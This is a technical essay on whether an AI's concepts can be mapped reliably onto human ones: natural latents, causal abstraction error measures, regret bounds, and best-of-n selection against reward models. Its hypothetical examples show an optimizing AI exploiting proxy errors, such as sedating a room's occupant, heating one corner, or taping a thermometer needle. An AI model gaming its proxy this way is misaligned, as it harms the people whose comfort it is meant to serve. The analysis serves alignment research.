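According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the world makes certain summaries useful to almost any mind, so very different minds end up with the same high-level concepts. If this is true, the map between an AI's concepts and human ones might have few errors to exploit.

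*Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains that a neural network can match human predictions, producing much the same text, and still have wildly different internals, perhaps so different that no faithful map to human concepts exists. It argues that this is unlikely, because even fairly primitive interpretability methods suggest that the concepts inside networks aren't totally alien. Sceptics reply that current networks learn from text, photographs and code that people made, so they would probably pick up human concepts even if the hypothesis were false, and a system trained on very different data might not.

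Wentworth and Lorell derive their guarantee that one agent's concept is a function of another's from a more general theorem. Here, X₁ and X₂ are the two parts of the world on which the agents' predictions agree. A variable Λ mediates between the parts if they are independent once Λ is known. A variable Λ′ is redundant if either part alone determines it. The theorem is that any mediating variable determines any redundant one. Roughly, this is because Λ has to contain everything the two parts have in common, which includes Λ′.

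A natural latent of two variables, X₁ and X₂, is a variable that makes them independent once it is known (mediation) and can be computed from either one alone (redundancy). If a human concept is a natural latent, any mediating variable the AI uses contains enough information to compute it, though that variable may look very strange. The guarantee requires redundancy because the AI might use X₁ or X₂ itself as its mediating variable, so the concept must be computable from each.

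Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately, and the theorem has a version for that case:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The left side is the average uncertainty about Λ′, in bits, that remains once Λ is known. The first error, ε_med, measures how far the two parts are from being independent given Λ. The second, ε_red, bounds the average uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing only one part.

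In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, someone flips a coin in two batches of 1,000. The coin's bias is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is the side that comes up more often in the first batch. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about Λ′ is 0.058 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that, given the bias, the average uncertainty about Λ′ is at most about 0.12 bits.

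The translation is very good on average, but almost all the uncertainty comes from the 6% of coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. For most other coins, the winning side is practically certain. For a perfectly fair coin, the uncertainty is close to 1 bit, the maximum for a question with two answers. If an agent chooses the coin and has some reason to choose a fair one, the uncertainty is about eight times the guaranteed limit. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies when every bias is equally likely.

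Bits aren't units of value, either. The bound treats the question of whether the occupant is alive like any other yes-or-no question.

### When the agent changes the distribution

The theorem's conditions all refer to one probability distribution over observations, which both agents share. An optimizer can violate them by acting, or just by learning more than people know.

The weakest point is the assumption that the two agents make the same predictions. In the discussion of the paper's online version, Wentworth and Lorell say that the theorems aren't always robust when the agents agree only approximately. They expect this problem to arise when an AI gathers new information. A variant based on Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis, is robust to approximate agreement.

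Redundancy can fail as well, as it does when all the heat goes into one corner of the room.

Even if every condition holds again after the agent acts, the correct translation may have changed. Silence might be an almost perfect sign of comfort in rooms where nobody uses drugs, but an equally reliable sign of discomfort in cold rooms where an agent sedates everyone. A theorem applied to each kind of room separately could guarantee a good translation for each, but not that the same translation works for both. An agent that learned its translation in drug-free rooms and then started sedating people would be using the wrong one.

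Some concepts may fall outside the theorem. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's online version commented that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. The feelings of someone who can't speak are a plausible example. There is also a looser kind of natural latent, which the observations need not determine. Wentworth and Lorell had announced a proof that whenever one of these exists, a strict one exists too, but they withdrew it because of a fatal flaw and left the problem open.

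None of this counts against the natural abstraction hypothesis. People have concepts for drugs, uneven heating and unconsciousness, and a capable AI may well have them too. But the theorems can't guarantee that a map fitted to ordinary situations will stay accurate in the situations an optimizer creates.

### If the hypothesis is false

In the standard thought experiment, an AI models the whole world directly as quantum fields. No real computer could do this, but it is a useful extreme case. The model includes people, since they are made of those fields, but the AI reasons without the concept of a person. Anyone giving it an instruction would have to specify the instruction entirely in terms of quantum fields.

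This AI could still talk to people by predicting the effects of sounds from its loudspeaker and producing those that serve its goals. It could pass an exam by predicting which answers the examiner will mark as correct, without considering what the questions mean. Fluent conversation would therefore be poor evidence that it plans with human concepts.

People could tell a powerful AI to use their own definition of comfort, expecting it to work out easily what they would call comfortable. This may work while someone is there to answer, because the AI can predict the answer from the physics of the person's body, and training can reward correct predictions. But the same training would also reward an AI that predicts something else that coincides with the answer, such as the pressure waves at the spot where the person usually stands. The two predictions differ only when nobody is standing there.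 Some pressure waves would still maximize the learned function, but they would no longer have anything to do with comfort.

This resembles the human simulator in the SmartVault, but is worse in that the quantum AI's stand-in may not correspond to any human judgement, whereas the simulator's reports match what a person would believe. Keeping people present for important decisions would help, as would training methods that make the intended generalization more likely. But if the hypothesis is false, errors could occur almost anywhere outside the training situations, not only in strange corner cases.

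### When the pull exists

The agent chooses a worse plan only when that plan's overestimate, relative to the best plan, is larger than the true value lost by choosing it. If the unheated room with a sedated occupant has a true value of 0, the overestimate is 10 points and the loss is 7. If τ overrated sedated occupants by only 6 points, the agent would heat the room properly, even though its map would still be wrong.

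The agent must also be able to carry out the overrated plan, and its search, which includes generating plans, must be able to reach it. Knowing about the error must not change the plan's score. This condition holds when the goal is V∘τ but not when it is G.

An agent that wants comfort directly can meet all of these conditions. Here the error is the difference between a plan's value under the agent's concept of comfort and the value people would give the plan if they understood it.

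## What does a bound on the worst-case error guarantee?

An agent loses true value only if the proxy overrates its choice, relative to the best option, by at least the amount lost. If every error is small, the loss must be small too, so the natural quantity to limit is the worst-case error, the largest error over all allowed interventions. If it is small, the human model doesn't badly misjudge any allowed plan, so the agent can't find one that it does, no matter how many plans it searches.

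This guarantee is easy to prove, but it holds only under conditions that a map between an AI's model and a human's may not meet.

### The largest gap between the two routes

Beckers and colleagues relax the exactness condition by asking how far apart the high-level states at the end of the two routes can be. They start from a distance d between high-level states, for example the number of comfort points by which two states differ, and define the error of the abstraction as

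d_τ(M_L, M_H) = min over τ_U of max over u and i of d(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)))

For each allowed intervention i and each setting u of the background conditions, the formula measures the distance between the states that the two routes produce, then takes the largest of these distances. This maximum depends on τ_U, the map that translates the background conditions, so the formula takes its smallest value over every τ_U that covers all the high-level settings. If the result is at most α, the high-level model is a τ-α approximate abstraction of the low-level one. With α = 0, this is the exact definition again.

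Beckers and colleagues take the minimum, which assumes the best translation of background conditions, because they don't think this translation plays a major role. An agent that relies on the guarantee has to use that translation too.

In the room with an occupant, suppose τ maps the occupant's comfort correctly and the only allowed actions are even heating and the hot corner. The two routes agree for even heating and differ by 10 points for the hot corner. The abstraction's error is therefore 10, and adding a thousand actions that the human model predicts perfectly would not lower it.

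For models with probabilities, Beckers and colleagues average the distance over the background conditions but still take the worst intervention. A day on which the boiler fails is therefore weighted by its probability, while a badly modelled action counts in full. This suits an agent that can choose its actions but not the background conditions. They also suggest limiting the probability of a serious error. Suppose the two routes differ by a point of comfort or more on at most 2% of days, whatever the agent does. On a ten-point scale, the average error is then at most 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.2 points.

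### Comparing whole distributions

Other researchers compare probability distributions over high-level outcomes. The most common version, which Eigil Rischel introduced in 2020, measures the gap between the two routes by the Jensen-Shannon distance and takes the largest gap over all interventions. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, explain this distance with a guessing game. One player flips a fair coin to decide which of two distributions to draw an outcome from, then shows a second player the outcome but not the coin. The distance is the square root of the information, in bits, that the outcome gives about the coin. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common.

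*Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) also uses the largest gap, to make the evaluation robust, but mentions that a mean might suit other purposes. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) searches for the map that minimizes the largest gap, and uses the method to combine data on battery manufacturing from laboratories in France and the UK. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) uses a more general framework, with separate operators for combining errors over environments and over interventions.

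The choice of error measure matters when several abstractions form a chain, as they might if an AI's model is mapped to the human one through intermediate models. Rischel and Weichwald give the example of a room with two air conditioners. One simplification of the temperature model ignores the second air conditioner, and a further one ignores the first as well. When both machines are at their top setting, the two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39 under the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common way to compare distributions. The error of the whole chain is 1.52, more than twice the sum. The original model predicts a temperature above the lowest level in 39% of cases, and the final one in 0.01%. With the Jensen-Shannon distance, the steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the chain has an error of 0.37. Rischel and Weichwald prove that, under this measure, the error of a chain never exceeds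 the sum of the errors of its steps.

The AI's model is itself only an approximation of the world, and Beckers and colleagues show that abstracting from it can magnify its errors. Suppose the human model is an exact abstraction of the AI's model, and the AI's predictions are always within α of the truth. The human model can still be wrong by as much as kα, where k is the most that τ magnifies a difference between low-level states. For example, if τ classifies water pipes as frozen or not frozen, an error of a tenth of a degree near 0°C can change the prediction from an intact pipe to a burst one.

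### From small errors to small regret

Suppose an agent plans inside the human model. Its score for an action a is P(a) = V(M_H(ω(a))), leaving out the background conditions. Assume for now that τ has no translation error, so the action's true value is G(a) = V(τ(M_L(a))).

Two numbers are needed. One is α, the worst-case error. The other, L, limits how sharply value can change from one high-level state to another:

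|V(x) − V(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

for all high-level states x and y. If d counts comfort points and each point is worth one unit of value, L is 1.

For any allowed action, the two routes lead to states at most α apart, so the score differs from the true value by at most Lα. Let a be the action with the highest score and b the action with the highest true value. Then

G(b) ≤ P(b) + Lα ≤ P(a) + Lα ≤ G(a) + 2Lα

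The outer steps use the limit on the error, once for b and once for a. The middle step holds because the agent preferred a. Subtracting G(a) from both ends gives

regret ≤ 2Lα

Under this bound, the winner's average error can never exceed Lα, however many allowed actions the agent considers. With normally distributed noise, it nearly doubled when the search grew from a hundred options to a million.

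If the agent stops early, at an action whose score is within δ of the highest, the same steps give a regret of at most 2Lα + δ. More optimization therefore improves the guarantee, because it reduces δ without changing 2Lα.

### Why the factor is 2

The factor comes from two errors in opposite directions, and an example with two options shows that no smaller factor would suffice. Suppose value equals comfort, so L is 1, and every prediction is within 1 point of the truth.

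| Action | True comfort | Comfort predicted by the human model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 |
| B | 5.01 | 6.01 |

The agent picks B and loses 1.99 points, just under the bound of 2. The loss gets arbitrarily close to 2 as B's true comfort approaches 5.

If the human model never underrates the best action, only one of the two errors can contribute to the regret, which is then at most Lα. More generally, the regret is at most the largest error minus the smallest, counting underestimates as negative. The worst-case error can be much larger than this difference. For example, if a model overrates every action by exactly 50 points and L is 1, the bound based on the worst-case error is 100, but the actual regret is zero.

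Even a cleverer agent can't avoid the loss by learning from experience if it sees the world only through the abstraction. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) proves this with a problem that has four states and two actions. The abstraction merges two of the states, which have the same rewards but different best actions. Their transition probabilities differ by a total of η, which is the error of the abstraction. An agent that can't tell the two states apart chooses the wrong action half the time, and each mistake lowers its chance of entering a state that keeps giving reward by η/2. With η = 0.1, that is 5 percentage points.

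For episodes of a fixed length, the agent's regret per episode is therefore proportional to the error, and its total regret grows linearly with the number of episodes. A standard learning algorithm that sees all four states does much better over a long run, because its total regret grows only as about the square root of time.

### When does the best action stay best?

In their work on bandit problems, Zennaro and colleagues study a similar guarantee in the opposite direction. Their agent has already solved the detailed problem and wants to reuse what it learned in the coarse one. It translates a detailed action with ω, carries out the translation in the coarse problem, and collects its reward there. (An agent that plans in the human model does the reverse, choosing by coarse predictions and then acting in the detailed world.)

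Write μ(a) for the expected reward of an action in the detailed problem and μ′(ω(a)) for that of its translation. With c for the worst-case consistency error and s for the worst-case reward discrepancy, their limit on the difference is

|μ(a) − μ′(ω(a))| ≤ c + s

Zennaro and colleagues measure both errors with a Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. The means of two distributions can't differ by more than this distance, so replacing the detailed rewards with their translations shifts the mean by at most s, and then replacing the translations with the coarse model's predictions shifts it by at most c.

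The best action therefore stays best after translation if its expected reward exceeds that of every worse action by at least 2(c + s). Suppose the best action has an expected reward of 0.8 and the runner-up has 0.6. If c + s is below 0.1, the best action's translation is worth more than 0.7 and the runner-up's is worth less than 0.7, so their order can't change. If c + s is exactly 0.1, the two can tie at 0.7.

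The same reasoning applies to the agent that plans in the human model. If 2Lα is smaller than the gap between the best action and the next best, the agent chooses the best action, because any other would have more regret than the bound allows. In the room, the gap between even heating and the hot corner is 8, so any error below 4 would have been small enough. But the condition is hard to meet when many options are similar. A heater that can hold any temperature has settings almost as good as the best one, so even a tiny error can change which setting the agent chooses, although the regret stays small.

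The condition limits c + s, not just c, so even an exact abstraction (c = 0) can misplace the best action. In one of Zennaro and colleagues' counterexamples, the detailed problem has three possible rewards. The coarse model merges the lower two into 0 and counts the highest as 1.

| | Chance of 1.0 | Chance of 1.1 | Chance of 1.2 | Expected reward, detailed | Expected reward, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
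| Action 0 | 25% | 35% | 40% | 1.115 | 0.40 |
| Action 1 | 45% | 10% | 45% | 1.100 | 0.45 |

The coarse model correctly predicts the probability of the highest reward for both actions, so the consistency error is zero. Yet action 0 is the better action in the detailed problem and the worse one in the coarse problem. The reward discrepancy is at least 1.115 − 0.40 = 0.715, while the gap between the two actions is only 0.015.

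In their other counterexample, two actions lead to a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, and the coarse model has the same probabilities. The map swaps the names of the actions and the names of the rewards. The two swaps cancel out, so every prediction is consistent, but the map translates the better action into the worse one. Requiring the map to keep rewards in order rules out this case, but not the one in the table.

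An agent that keeps repeating the wrong action loses the same amount each time. In the table's example, it loses 0.05 per round, or 50 after a thousand rounds. An agent that imitates every action of the detailed agent, including its early experiments, has the same problem in the long run.

Zennaro and colleagues suggest transferring the estimated rewards instead, each with a margin that includes the consistency error. The agent discards an action only if the highest reward in its margin is no higher than the lowest reward in another action's margin, and it learns about the remaining actions by trying them. In a simulated advertising problem based on data from Adobe, their transfer methods did better than a standard algorithm that started from scratch in the coarse problem. Discarding actions this way requires a known limit on the error, and they leave estimating that limit to future work.

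Dyer and colleagues prove the result for choices that go from the coarse model to the detailed world. Let R be the regret in the detailed problem, R′ the regret in the coarse one, and b the action that is truly best. For any action a,

R(a) ≤ R′(ω(a)) + 2(c + s) − R′(ω(b))

If the agent picks the action that the coarse model rates highest, R′(ω(a)) is zero and the regret is at most 2(c + s), which corresponds to 2Lα. The last term can only lower this limit. For example, if c + s is 1 and the coarse model rates the truly best action half a point below the action the agent picked, the regret is at most 1.5 points.

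### Actions outside the list

These guarantees hold only for allowed interventions. In Beckers and Halpern's election model, which counts votes only in blocs, an agent that can bribe individual voters has options the bound doesn't cover.

The same high-level action can also have many low-level versions. Rischel and Weichwald consider a model in which T is the reading of a room thermometer at noon. Someone could set T by holding a lighter next to the thermometer, or by taping the needle in place. A model of the room might predict the effects of heaters and air conditioners very well, and its worst-case error would be small if the list contained only those. But it would be of little use for predicting how an agent that tapes the needle in place will affect the people in the room.

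Removing the hot corner from the list brings the regret bound down to 0, but this protects people only if something actually prevents the agent from heating one corner. (A more capable agent may also find actions that nobody thought to list.)

### The distance has to register what people value

Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance open because it depends on the application. Their example is a model with five variables, including a person's gender and height, and a distance that weights each variable. A researcher who isn't interested in gender can set its weight to zero, so wrong predictions about gender don't count as errors.

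This is a serious problem only if people value the variable. Suppose the human model contains both the mean temperature and the occupant's comfort, but the distance compares only temperatures. For the hot corner, both routes give 21°C, so the worst-case error is 0 even though the predicted comfort is wrong by 10 points. The proof fails because two states at distance 0 differ in value by 10, so no L exists.

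A small positive weight doesn't have this effect. If the distance counts each comfort point as 0.01, the hot corner's error falls from 10 to 0.1, but L rises from 1 to 100 and the regret bound stays the same. So a small α isn't evidence of a small loss unless L is also given.

The distance can also include differences that don't affect value. If it includes the colour of the heater's indicator light, a model that predicts comfort perfectly can have a large error, and the regret bound is then correct but needlessly loose. The ideal distance would be the difference in value, |V(x) − V(y)|, which makes L equal to 1, but measuring the error would then require knowing V.

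Rischel and Weichwald object to this approach because choosing a distance means deciding how much the high-level variables matter before knowing whether they are any good. They also argue that someone who knows exactly what the model is for could judge it directly by the actions it recommends. They prefer the Jensen-Shannon distance because it doesn't depend on such a choice.

If the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two models' predictions is D, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that their expected values for any value function with a limited range differ by at most about 1.18 × D times that range. But the distance ignores how far apart the predicted values are. If one model predicts exactly 21.0°C, the distance is 1, the maximum, whether the other predicts exactly 21.1°C or exactly 210°C.

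### Errors that both routes share

The derivation assumed that τ has no translation error. If the translation error can be as large as t for some actions, the limit on regret becomes 2(Lα + t). t can be large even when α is small. For the sedated occupant in the hot-corner room, both routes give the same wrong result, so the distance is 0 while the translation error is 10.

If an agent predicts in detail and uses τ only to score the outcome, α does not affect its regret, which is bounded only by 2t.

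An abstraction can reach zero error by representing nothing. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas describe a laboratory that wants to simplify its model of lung cancer. Its first candidate has an error of about 0.385, while a trivial model has an error of 0 but carries no information. If the human model had only one possible state, both routes would always end in that state, every action would get the same score, and the agent could do anything without violating the bound.

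They therefore also propose measuring information loss. One version maps the coarse model's prediction back to the detailed level by spreading each coarse state's probability evenly over all the detailed states that translate to it. It then compares the result with the detailed model's prediction. This could reveal that "comfortable" covers both sedated and wide-awake occupants. But it would also count every draught and speck of dust that τ leaves out, so a high information loss doesn't show that anything valuable is missing.

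### A bound larger than the scale

Even when all the conditions hold, the bound may be too large to be useful. In the room, L is 1 and the hot corner makes α equal to 10, so the regret is at most 20. Leaving energy aside, no choice could lose more than 10 points, because comfort runs from 0 to 10, so even the worst choice satisfies the bound. The actual regret, with energy included, is 8. The bound would exclude some outcomes only if α were below 5.

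The first candidate in the lung cancer example has a similar problem. If the agent's value function depends on the predicted health outcome, the bound on regret from an error of 0.385 is still at least about nine-tenths of the full range of values.

One badly modelled action is enough to cause this. Suppose the human model is right about 999,999 actions and overrates the hot corner by 10 points. The bound is 20, as before. The bound isn't overly pessimistic for an agent that searches all million actions, since it may well pick the hot corner. But the bound would also be 20 if the model's only error were to underrate a mediocre action by 10 points. That error would do no harm, because it would only lead the agent to avoid an action that wasn't the best anyway.

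Beckers and colleagues offer another definition for abstractions that are meant to leave out rare boundary cases. It weights each low-level way of carrying out an action by its probability.

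## What does a bound on the average error guarantee?

The probability-weighted definition from Beckers and colleagues suits people who know their own actions only at the high level. Someone who sets a thermostat to 21°C doesn't choose or see what happens to each cell of air, but may know enough about the heater to judge how likely each heating pattern is. The average error weights the error for each pattern by that probability.

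How much protection it gives depends on which choices it averages over, and on whether the agent controls them.

### Averaging over the ways to carry out an action

Beckers and colleagues start from an intervention distribution. It gives the probability Pr(i | j) that a high-level intervention j comes about through the low-level intervention i, and this probability is positive exactly when i translates to j. The error of the abstraction is then

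min over τ_U of max over j of Σ_u Pr(u) Σ_i Pr(i | j) × d(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), j))

For each high-level intervention, the formula averages the distance between the two routes, both over the background conditions u and over the ways i of carrying out the intervention. It then takes the largest of these averages. (The minimum again picks the best translation of the background conditions.)

Suppose the heater's fan fails one time in 1,000, and each failure produces a hot corner. The worst-case error for "set T to 21" is 10 points of comfort, but the average error is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 points. If no other temperature setting has a larger average, 0.01 is the error of the whole abstraction.

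This guarantee is useful to the person at the thermostat, who chooses j while the heater supplies i with the stated probabilities. The argument behind the 2Lα bound also works for expected values, so a person who relies on the human model loses at most 0.02 points on average, leaving energy aside. The maximum over j is needed here because the person might choose any setting, including the one the model predicts worst.

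An AI that controls each cell of air also chooses i. It can carry out "set T to 21" by always heating one corner, which makes the error 10 every time. The definition takes the worst case over temperatures but only an average over heating patterns, and choosing the pattern is what lets the AI reach an overrated plan.

Someone also has to choose the probabilities used in the average. One of the measures that Zennaro and colleagues define in their work on lung cancer models spreads the probability of a high-level action evenly over all the low-level actions that translate to it. They warn that this may be physically meaningless. In the ten-cell room, if every way of dividing the heat were equally likely, the hottest cell would average 61.5°C and the coolest 2.1°C. The human model's average error would be very large under this distribution, but very small under one based on real heaters.

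### Averaging over the actions too

Other measures average the error without taking any maximum. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) defines an error with two variants. One draws a high-level intervention at random and then a low-level intervention compatible with it, and the other draws the low-level intervention directly. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* also puts a probability distribution over the low-level interventions. A full average gives even the person at the thermostat a weaker guarantee. If people hardly ever choose 35°C, a model that is badly wrong about 35°C can still have a small average error.

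Researchers who try to explain neural networks mostly use an average called interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate it with a network that takes four shapes as input and determines whether the first pair and the second pair both match or both differ. The high-level model is a short algorithm that checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers.

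To test whether the network works this way, an experimenter gives it triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". The experimenter then sets the neurons that supposedly store the first check to the values they would have for an input whose first pair doesn't match. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, the answer should change to "true". The accuracy is the proportion of such swaps, drawn from a chosen distribution, after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

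Geiger and colleagues built their network by hand so that every swap succeeds. With a trained network, the score is usually below 100%. Their example allows 531,441 swaps that replace both checks at once, so an accuracy of 99.9% on these would mean about 530 failures. The score alone does not show which swaps fail. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) makes this criticism and proposes a method for finding the groups of inputs on which an abstraction never fails.

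Geiger and colleagues treat this accuracy as a special case of a general recipe, which combines a way to compare high-level states, a probability distribution over interventions and a statistic, such as the mean, that reduces the results to one number. Their arithmetic example shows how much the choice of statistic can matter. The low-level model adds two whole numbers, and the high-level model keeps only the tens. For 27 + 15, adding first gives 42, which becomes 40, while rounding down first gives 20 + 10 = 30. The two results differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, and otherwise agree. If all last digits are equally likely, they differ 45% of the time, so the mean error is 4.5, while the maximum is 10. Someone who picks the numbers can make the error 0 or 10.

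### What a good average can hide

Measurements on real networks show large gaps between average and worst cases. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly does one task by itself. One of the three is meant to complete sentences like "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to …" with the right name. The researchers ran the network normally, then ran it again with the contribution of everything outside the circuit replaced by values from an unrelated input, and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two predictions.

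Over a million pairs of inputs, the divergence for this circuit averaged 5.15 but reached 14.64. The worst cases often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the network outside the circuit are dormant in most sentences and become active in these cases. A circuit for comparing years did better, with a mean of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31.

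They also propose reporting high percentiles, and calculate that 31,236 random samples are enough to get an upper limit on the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence. Such a limit is stricter than one on the mean, but it doesn't limit the errors beyond that percentile. For example, in the room with the unreliable fan, the 99th percentile of the error is 0.

The average error itself can change greatly with the distribution of tests. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compressed a network that recognizes handwritten digits, reducing one layer from 512 units to 256, and compared this abstraction with the original. Each test swapped some of the units' values from one image to another. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed on the digit in 98.4% of tests. With a 50% chance, they agreed in only 55.9%.

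Asiaee's main contribution is a statistical method for certifying such scores. The method stays valid even if the experimenter keeps checking the results and stops early. With the milder swaps, 93 tests were enough to certify an agreement of at least 90%. The certificate applies to the average under the declared distribution, and Asiaee recommends reporting results for several distributions, from weak to strong interventions. The certificate doesn't rule out rare failures. If one test in 1,000 would fail badly, there is a 91% chance that 93 tests include no such failure.

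### From the average error to the agent's error

A small average error does limit the agent's error if the agent's actions are not too different from those in the tests.

Let q(a) be the probability of action a under the distribution on which somebody measured the error, and π(a) the probability that the agent takes it. The average error is

ε = Σ q(a) × |e(a)|

where e(a) is the proxy value minus the true value, as before. The density ratio π(a)/q(a) is how many times likelier the agent is to take the action than the test distribution. If K is the largest density ratio over all actions, then

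Σ π(a) × |e(a)| = Σ [π(a)/q(a)] × q(a) × |e(a)| ≤ K × ε

The agent's expected error is therefore at most K times the average error. If the agent's actions follow the test distribution, K is 1. If the agent ever takes an action that the tests could not have included, q(a) is 0 for that action, K is infinite, and the bound guarantees nothing.

Regret also depends on errors about the actions that the agent passes over. Suppose K limits the density ratio of the best policy as well, and the agent's expected score is at least as high as that policy's. Then the steps that led to 2Lα give

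expected regret ≤ 2Kε

The condition on the best policy can require a large K. If the best policy always takes the same action, and that action made up a millionth of the tests, K is at least a million.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proved a bound of this form for agents that act over many steps. Their measure compares two reward functions by how well they correlate over a chosen distribution of situations, after removing differences that can't affect which behaviour is best. It runs from 0 to 1. If an agent optimizes one reward function and people care about the other, the regret is at most

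16 × K × (size of the true reward function) × (distance) / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number below 1, is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. K has to cover both the agent's policy and the truly best one, at every time step. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) has a similar theorem for a different distance, with the same K and 32 in place of 16.

### Picking the best of n

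The simplest optimizer draws n actions at random from the test distribution and takes the one with the highest proxy value. It can choose an action a only if a is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n × q(a). K is therefore at most n, and the expected error is at most n times the average error.

In the heating example, one pattern in 1,000 is bad. The human model overrates each bad pattern by 10 points and is exactly right about the others, so the average error ε is 0.01. If bad patterns also always get the highest scores, as the hot corner does because it saves energy, the agent picks a bad pattern whenever its sample of n patterns contains one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

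| Patterns sampled | Chance of picking a bad one | Expected error | Bound, n × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 6.3 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10.0 | 100 |

The bound is almost exact up to about a hundred samples. Beyond a thousand, it is no tighter than the worst-case error of 10.

A full maximizer considers every pattern and always picks a bad one, so its expected error is 10. If it picks bad patterns in proportion to how often heaters produce them, each has a density ratio of 1/0.001 = 1,000, and the bound Kε is exactly 10. If there are instead a thousand equally likely bad patterns and the maximizer always picks the same one, K is a million and the bound is 10,000, although the error is still 10.

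Like the worst-case error, the average error can be the same for this room and a harmless one. An ε of 0.01 could also come from a model that overrates every pattern by 0.01 points, or from one that underrates the bad patterns by 10 points, and neither model would mislead the maximizer.

### How large the density ratio gets

Density ratios multiply when an action has many independent parts. Suppose an agent sets ten cells of air independently, and each setting it picks is twice as likely under its policy as in the tests. The whole pattern is then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely under its policy.

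Asiaee's experiment has 256 units, so a typical test at a swap probability of 50% swaps 128 of them. Any particular set of 128 is about 6 × 10⁵⁶ times more likely to be swapped at 50% than at 10%. The bound therefore allows the disagreement of 1.6% to grow by at least that factor, so it sets no limit. The actual disagreement grew to 44.1%, about 28 times as much. The density ratio allows for the worst case, in which all the errors lie exactly where the new distribution has moved, but in this network the errors were more spread out.

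One could test on a distribution so broad that no policy can be far from it. Gleave and colleagues note that with a finite number of states and actions, K under a uniform distribution is at most the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For a toy world with 100 states and 4 actions, that is 40,000. If γ is 0.99, the multiplier in their bound is 16 × 40,000 × 100 = 64 million, before counting the size of the reward function. They recommend covering all plausible transitions and leaving out unlikely or impossible ones, because a smaller K gives a tighter bound. But an optimizer may bring about transitions that are unlikely under ordinary behaviour.

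K also depends on the policy the agent ends up with and on the best policy, which may not be known. Gleave and colleagues point out that computing these policies is often intractable, and that the environment itself may be unknown. Using the bound before running the optimizer requires restricting the policy in advance, which is the idea behind agents called quantilizers.

The converse of their theorem is false, because the regret can be small even when the distance between reward functions is large. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy gets the same return and the regret is zero.

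### Can a better algorithm avoid the factor?

The table assumes an unlucky arrangement of errors and a crude way of choosing. A better algorithm might lose less with the same proxy, so it matters whether the loss comes from the algorithm or from the information available to it.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied this question for language models. A model generates candidate responses to a prompt, a learned reward model scores them, and an algorithm decides which one to return. They measure the reward model's error by its average square over the responses that the language model normally gives. Call this ε². They also replace the largest density ratio with an average one,

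C = Σ π(a) × [π(a)/q(a)]

which they call coverage and which never exceeds K. For any policy, the expected error is at most about √(C × ε²). The bound can therefore stay small even if a few responses have enormous density ratios, provided the policy rarely gives them.

Their lower bound answers the question. For any algorithm that chooses a response using these samples and scores, and any value of C from 16 up to the largest that the language model permits, there is a case in which the algorithm's regret is at least

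¼ × √(C × ε²)

Here C is the coverage of the good policy that the algorithm is compared with. Suppose the reward model's typical error, the square root of ε², is 0.01. If C is 10,000, the regret can be at least 0.25, or 25 times the typical error. Taking more samples can't remove this loss, because the same scores are compatible with different true rewards. So a low error on ordinary responses doesn't ensure low regret. For a fixed C, though, the limit shrinks to zero as the error does.

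Huang and colleagues construct cases in which picking the best of n responses has regret of at least about √(n × ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors, even though the good policy has only modest coverage. Increasing the number of samples a hundredfold makes this lower bound ten times as large. As in the room, the loss grows because larger samples include more of the rare responses that the reward model overrates.

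In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that this verdict depends on how one measures value. For open-ended tasks such as conversation, people usually compare two responses rather than score each one, so the size of a reward difference may mean little. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often the chosen response beats a random one from the original model. The reward model's error, now written ε, is how often its ranking of two typical responses differs from people's true preference. If only one of these is a tie, the disagreement counts as half.

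By this measure, picking the best of n is close to optimal if one chooses n well. Its regret is at most of the order of

n × ε × log(1/ε)

plus a term for whatever the good policy does that n samples are too few to imitate. The first term comes from the density ratio of at most n, and it still grows with the search. Sriraman and Block also prove that no algorithm working from such samples and scores can do better in general, apart from the logarithm.

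In their proof, the reward model underestimates how much people value a set of responses that makes up at most a fraction ε of the original model's output. The good policy produces these responses many times as often as the original model does. The algorithm cannot find out which responses they are, so for some such set it produces them at most about twice as often as the original model. The average error is tiny because the set is rare, and the algorithm does worse than the good policy because it produces too few of these responses.

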